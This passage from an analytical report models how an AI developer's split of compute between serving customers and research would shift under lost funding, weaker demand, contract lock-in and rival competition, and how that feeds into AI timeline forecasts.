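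For the usual amount of serving in step 4, the model can use the company's most recent amount. A company may also reserve a minimum amount of computing power for research, as Anthropic does, and the model can treat that as a second ceiling on serving. But the reserve can last only as long as the company can pay its bills.

For step 6, suppose the company had planned to use 5 of its 50 research units for final runs, about the same share as OpenAI in 2024. If research falls to 25 units during a run and the company finishes the run, experiments fall from 45 units to 20, a 56% drop. If the shortage lasts, the company can plan a run half the size, which leaves 22.5 units for experiments. It is reasonable to assume the company does this after about a year. Within experiments, the timeline model can cut computing power for AI agents first.

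### When weaker models bring in less money

A company that cuts research will later have weaker models, and some of its customers will leave for better ones. The lost revenue then forces another cut. A simple way to represent this is

demand next year = demand this year × market growth × (own research ÷ rivals' research)^ε

The exponent ε measures how strongly customers react to the difference. If it is zero, they don't react at all.

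The company that has lost its investors and a tenth of its customers has 25 units for research, while each of its rivals still has 50. If ε is 0.15, it loses another 10% of its demand in the next year. If the market also doesn't grow, and enough contracts expire for the company to give up the chips it can't afford, its research then falls from 25 units to about 21, 16 and 10 over the following three years, even though conditions outside the company haven't worsened.

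If the rivals had also halved their research, the ratio would be 1 and this decline wouldn't occur. A credit squeeze therefore does more harm to a company when its rivals aren't affected, so a model of a single company needs an assumption about its rivals.

The value of 0.15 is invented, and there is very little evidence for estimating the real one. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to weaker models. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI, by contrast, had tripled its annualised revenue in a year, to more than $40 billion in August. That fits with customers reacting strongly to model quality, but Anthropic was also short of chips and cutting prices, so we can't separate the causes using one quarter.

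Customers probably take months, rather than years, to react. Open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A company that fell four months behind its leading rivals would have to compete with similarly capable open models that customers pay only to run.

### What can be estimated now

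| Input | Best available evidence | How to enter it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the fleet | Anthropic's filings, OpenAI's stated plans | Single figure |
| Other costs and savings | Anthropic's filings, press reports for OpenAI | Single figure or narrow range |
| Share of contracts the company can cancel | About 30% of the value of Anthropic's main contracts | Range |
| Revenue per dollar of serving compute | Anthropic's filings | Wide range |
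| New outside money | Terms of recent loans and investments | Scenarios |
| Demand | Usage limits, waiting customers, chip rents | Scenarios |
| Final runs as a share of research | Estimates of 10 to 23% at three companies | Range |
| Effect of weaker models on demand | One or two ambiguous episodes | Wide range that includes zero |

Anthropic's accounts are by far the most useful. OpenAI has not published a prospectus, but it would need to do so before listing on the stock market, which Parekh expects in 2027.

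In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) counts seven computing contracts worth a total of $630 billion and reports that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of that amount. It might avoid the other $189 billion. But these totals cover the life of the contracts, so a modeller can't tell from them how much of next year's bill the company could avoid.

Revenue per dollar of serving compute changes too quickly to treat as a constant. According to Kahn, Anthropic's cost of serving customers rose by 135% in a year, to $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, so it was about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025, when revenue was $1.16 billion. Each dollar of serving compute brought in about $1.14 then and $6.80 a year later. Before paying its staff, a company without outside money could spend at most 12% of its compute budget on research if each dollar of serving compute brought in $1.14, and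 at most 85% if it brought in $6.80.

Revenue divided by all compute spending is easier to find, but it is a poor substitute for gross margin because, as Sacra warns, it includes spending beyond serving.

Outside money is unlikely to stop all at once. The lenders who committed $34.5 billion for Anthropic's Google chips pay it out in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and Epoch AI expects them to have paid about $24 billion by summer 2027. Amazon has also offered Anthropic a credit facility, which opens as Amazon delivers computing capacity and expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A credit squeeze would probably block new deals first, so a model should let M decline over a year or two. M should also exclude loans that the company can spend only on additional equipment, unless C includes that equipment, because those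 loans can't pay for existing chips.

Demand can change faster than any of this. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry wasn't buying enough computing power to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion that year. Epoch AI found in June that demand for AI output was growing much faster than supply. A model of mid-2026 could therefore have ignored the limit that demand places on how much computing power goes to serving customers, but by late November some cloud companies had servers they couldn't sell.

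Demand and outside money may also fall together. Forlini notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with chips, own stakes in it and buy its products. Trouble at one of them could reduce Anthropic's funding, sales and capacity at the same time. A model that picks these values independently would underestimate the chance of all three falling together.

### Independent companies, divisions and small developers

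The rule fits independent companies best, and it matters more for OpenAI than for Anthropic. Even $40 billion in sales in 2026 wouldn't cover OpenAI's planned $50 billion compute bill, let alone salaries, so losing outside funding would affect it quickly. Anthropic has enough savings to stay clear of the floor for a year or more, so constant shares are a reasonable approximation for it over that time, as long as demand holds up.

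Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs don't have to pay their own costs, because their parent companies can cover those costs with money from advertising and other businesses. For these labs, the model should replace the floor on compute for serving customers with the parent's decision about how many chips to give the lab. The lab's training and research compete for chips with the parent's other uses as well as with the lab's own customers.

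Epoch AI estimates Google's division like this:

DeepMind's share = cloud share × DeepMind's part of cloud + (1 − cloud share) × DeepMind's part of the rest

Google's cloud business uses about half of the company's AI chips. Epoch AI's median estimates are that DeepMind's models take 35% of that half, mostly to serve business customers, and that DeepMind uses 57% of the other half, partly for research. If Google raised the cloud share to 60% and DeepMind still got 57% of the rest, DeepMind's chips outside the cloud business would fall from 28.5% to 22.8% of Google's total, a cut of a fifth. Google's guidance for 2026 was a cloud share of just over half, so it wasn't planning a change that large.

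At Meta, the AI lab competes for chips mainly with the system that recommends posts and advertisements. Epoch AI estimates the lab's share at about half, with a range of 33 to 80%. It is hard to guess what Meta would do in a downturn, because recommendations bring in money now but the company could afford to protect the lab.

Alphabet's accounts give a rough measure of the parent company's commitment. Its spending on "Alphabet-level activities", which mainly covers shared AI research, rose from $10.5 billion in 2024 to $16.8 billion in 2025, and reached $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The category also includes staff, legal and charitable costs. A modeller who converts this spending into chips should use a lower price than for OpenAI, because Google makes many of its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI suggests under $1 per H100e-hour.

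The rule also needs to change for developers with few chips. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. A small company can cut experiments a little at a time, but it may not be able to shrink its final runs, because a much smaller model might not sell. Z.ai spent about $27 million of its $216 million research compute budget on final runs. If the research budget halved and spending on final runs stayed the same, experiments would lose 57% of their funding.

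Small developers also depend more directly on investors. Z.ai's sales are too small for it to close its funding gap by shifting chips to serving customers, so each dollar that investors withdraw cuts research spending by roughly a dollar, or more if the company can't cancel its contracts.

### Could the company find more chips?

The rule so far assumes that a company can only divide the chips it already has. But even the largest developers use only part of the world's AI chips, so a company with money could rent more while others are cutting back.

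OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The five largest developers probably used less than half. These shares depend on how quickly buyers install new chips. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six.

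The leading companies' share of the world's computing capacity was already growing. OpenAI's capacity quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept up that pace in 2026, together they now use about 20 to 27% of the total. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that start with 20% and increase their share by a third each year reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry produced chips.

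A downturn could speed this up by making chips cheaper, but a company with long contracts may be unable to benefit. The company in the earlier example kept 70 units after losing its investors and some customers. If it can't cancel the contracts for those units, they use up its entire $70 billion compute budget, so it can't rent cheaper chips elsewhere. A rival with the same budget and no contracts could rent 100 units after a 30% fall in rents. If each used 45 units for serving, the rival would have 55 left for research and the first company would have 25.

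The model can represent this by calculating the fleet in two parts:

fleet = chips under contract + remaining compute budget ÷ current rent

Whether AI developers get the chips at all depends on the chips' owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. If customers stop renting the chips, these companies can lower rents or use the chips for their own AI. Google and Meta might therefore gain research compute in a squeeze that hurts OpenAI and Anthropic.

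A timeline model that forecasts when the first company will reach some capability should follow whichever company has the most research compute. Which company that is may change during a downturn. If the model followed only the company in trouble, it would overstate the delay.

If credit tightens for all the companies at once, however, they can't all get around it by renting one another's chips, so the total amount of compute matters. That total would probably keep growing for a while. Epoch AI points out that the world's stock of AI compute can grow for years even if yearly spending on it stays flat, because new chips add to the old ones. A model should therefore usually treat a credit squeeze as slower growth in total compute rather than as a decline.

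### Does the extra detail help?

METR's case for simple models also applies to this rule, which needs at least eight uncertain inputs and magnifies errors in them near the floor. In the example where the company lost both investors and customers, each dollar of serving compute earned $2 and research had 25 units. A 10% error in the $2 figure would change research's compute by more than a third, to 16 units if the true figure were $1.80 or 34 units if it were $2.20.

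A modeller could instead try several constant shares. With a fleet of 70 units, research shares of 30 to 70% give 21 to 49 units, almost the same range as the four outcomes at the start. This method is better for someone who wants only the outer limits, because it requires no guesses about margins or savings.

Past data suggest roughly how wide the range should be. Applying OpenAI's 74% research share from 2024 to its 2025 budget would predict $12 billion for research, about 50% more than the $8 billion implied by the roughly even split that Epoch AI reports. Applying Anthropic's 60% share from 2025 to the first half of 2026 would predict $5.4 billion, while the actual figure is probably $6.0 billion to $6.5 billion. Even in good times, assuming a constant share produced errors of 10 to 50% within about a year, too high for OpenAI and too low for Anthropic.

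But the rule makes research's share depend on what caused the shortage, which a range of constant shares doesn't do. It also connects research to the size of the fleet, so the model doesn't combine a severe loss of funding with generous research spending. A modeller studying how a credit squeeze would affect AI progress mainly wants to know about these connections.

A modeller can combine the two methods by using the rule to pick a research share for each of a few situations, then running the timeline model with a range around each share. For the example company, those shares are 40% if only the investors leave, 55% if only demand falls and savings cover the gap, and 36% of a smaller fleet if both happen without savings. If the forecast dates barely differ from those with a constant 50% share, the modeller can drop the rule and keep the simpler model.
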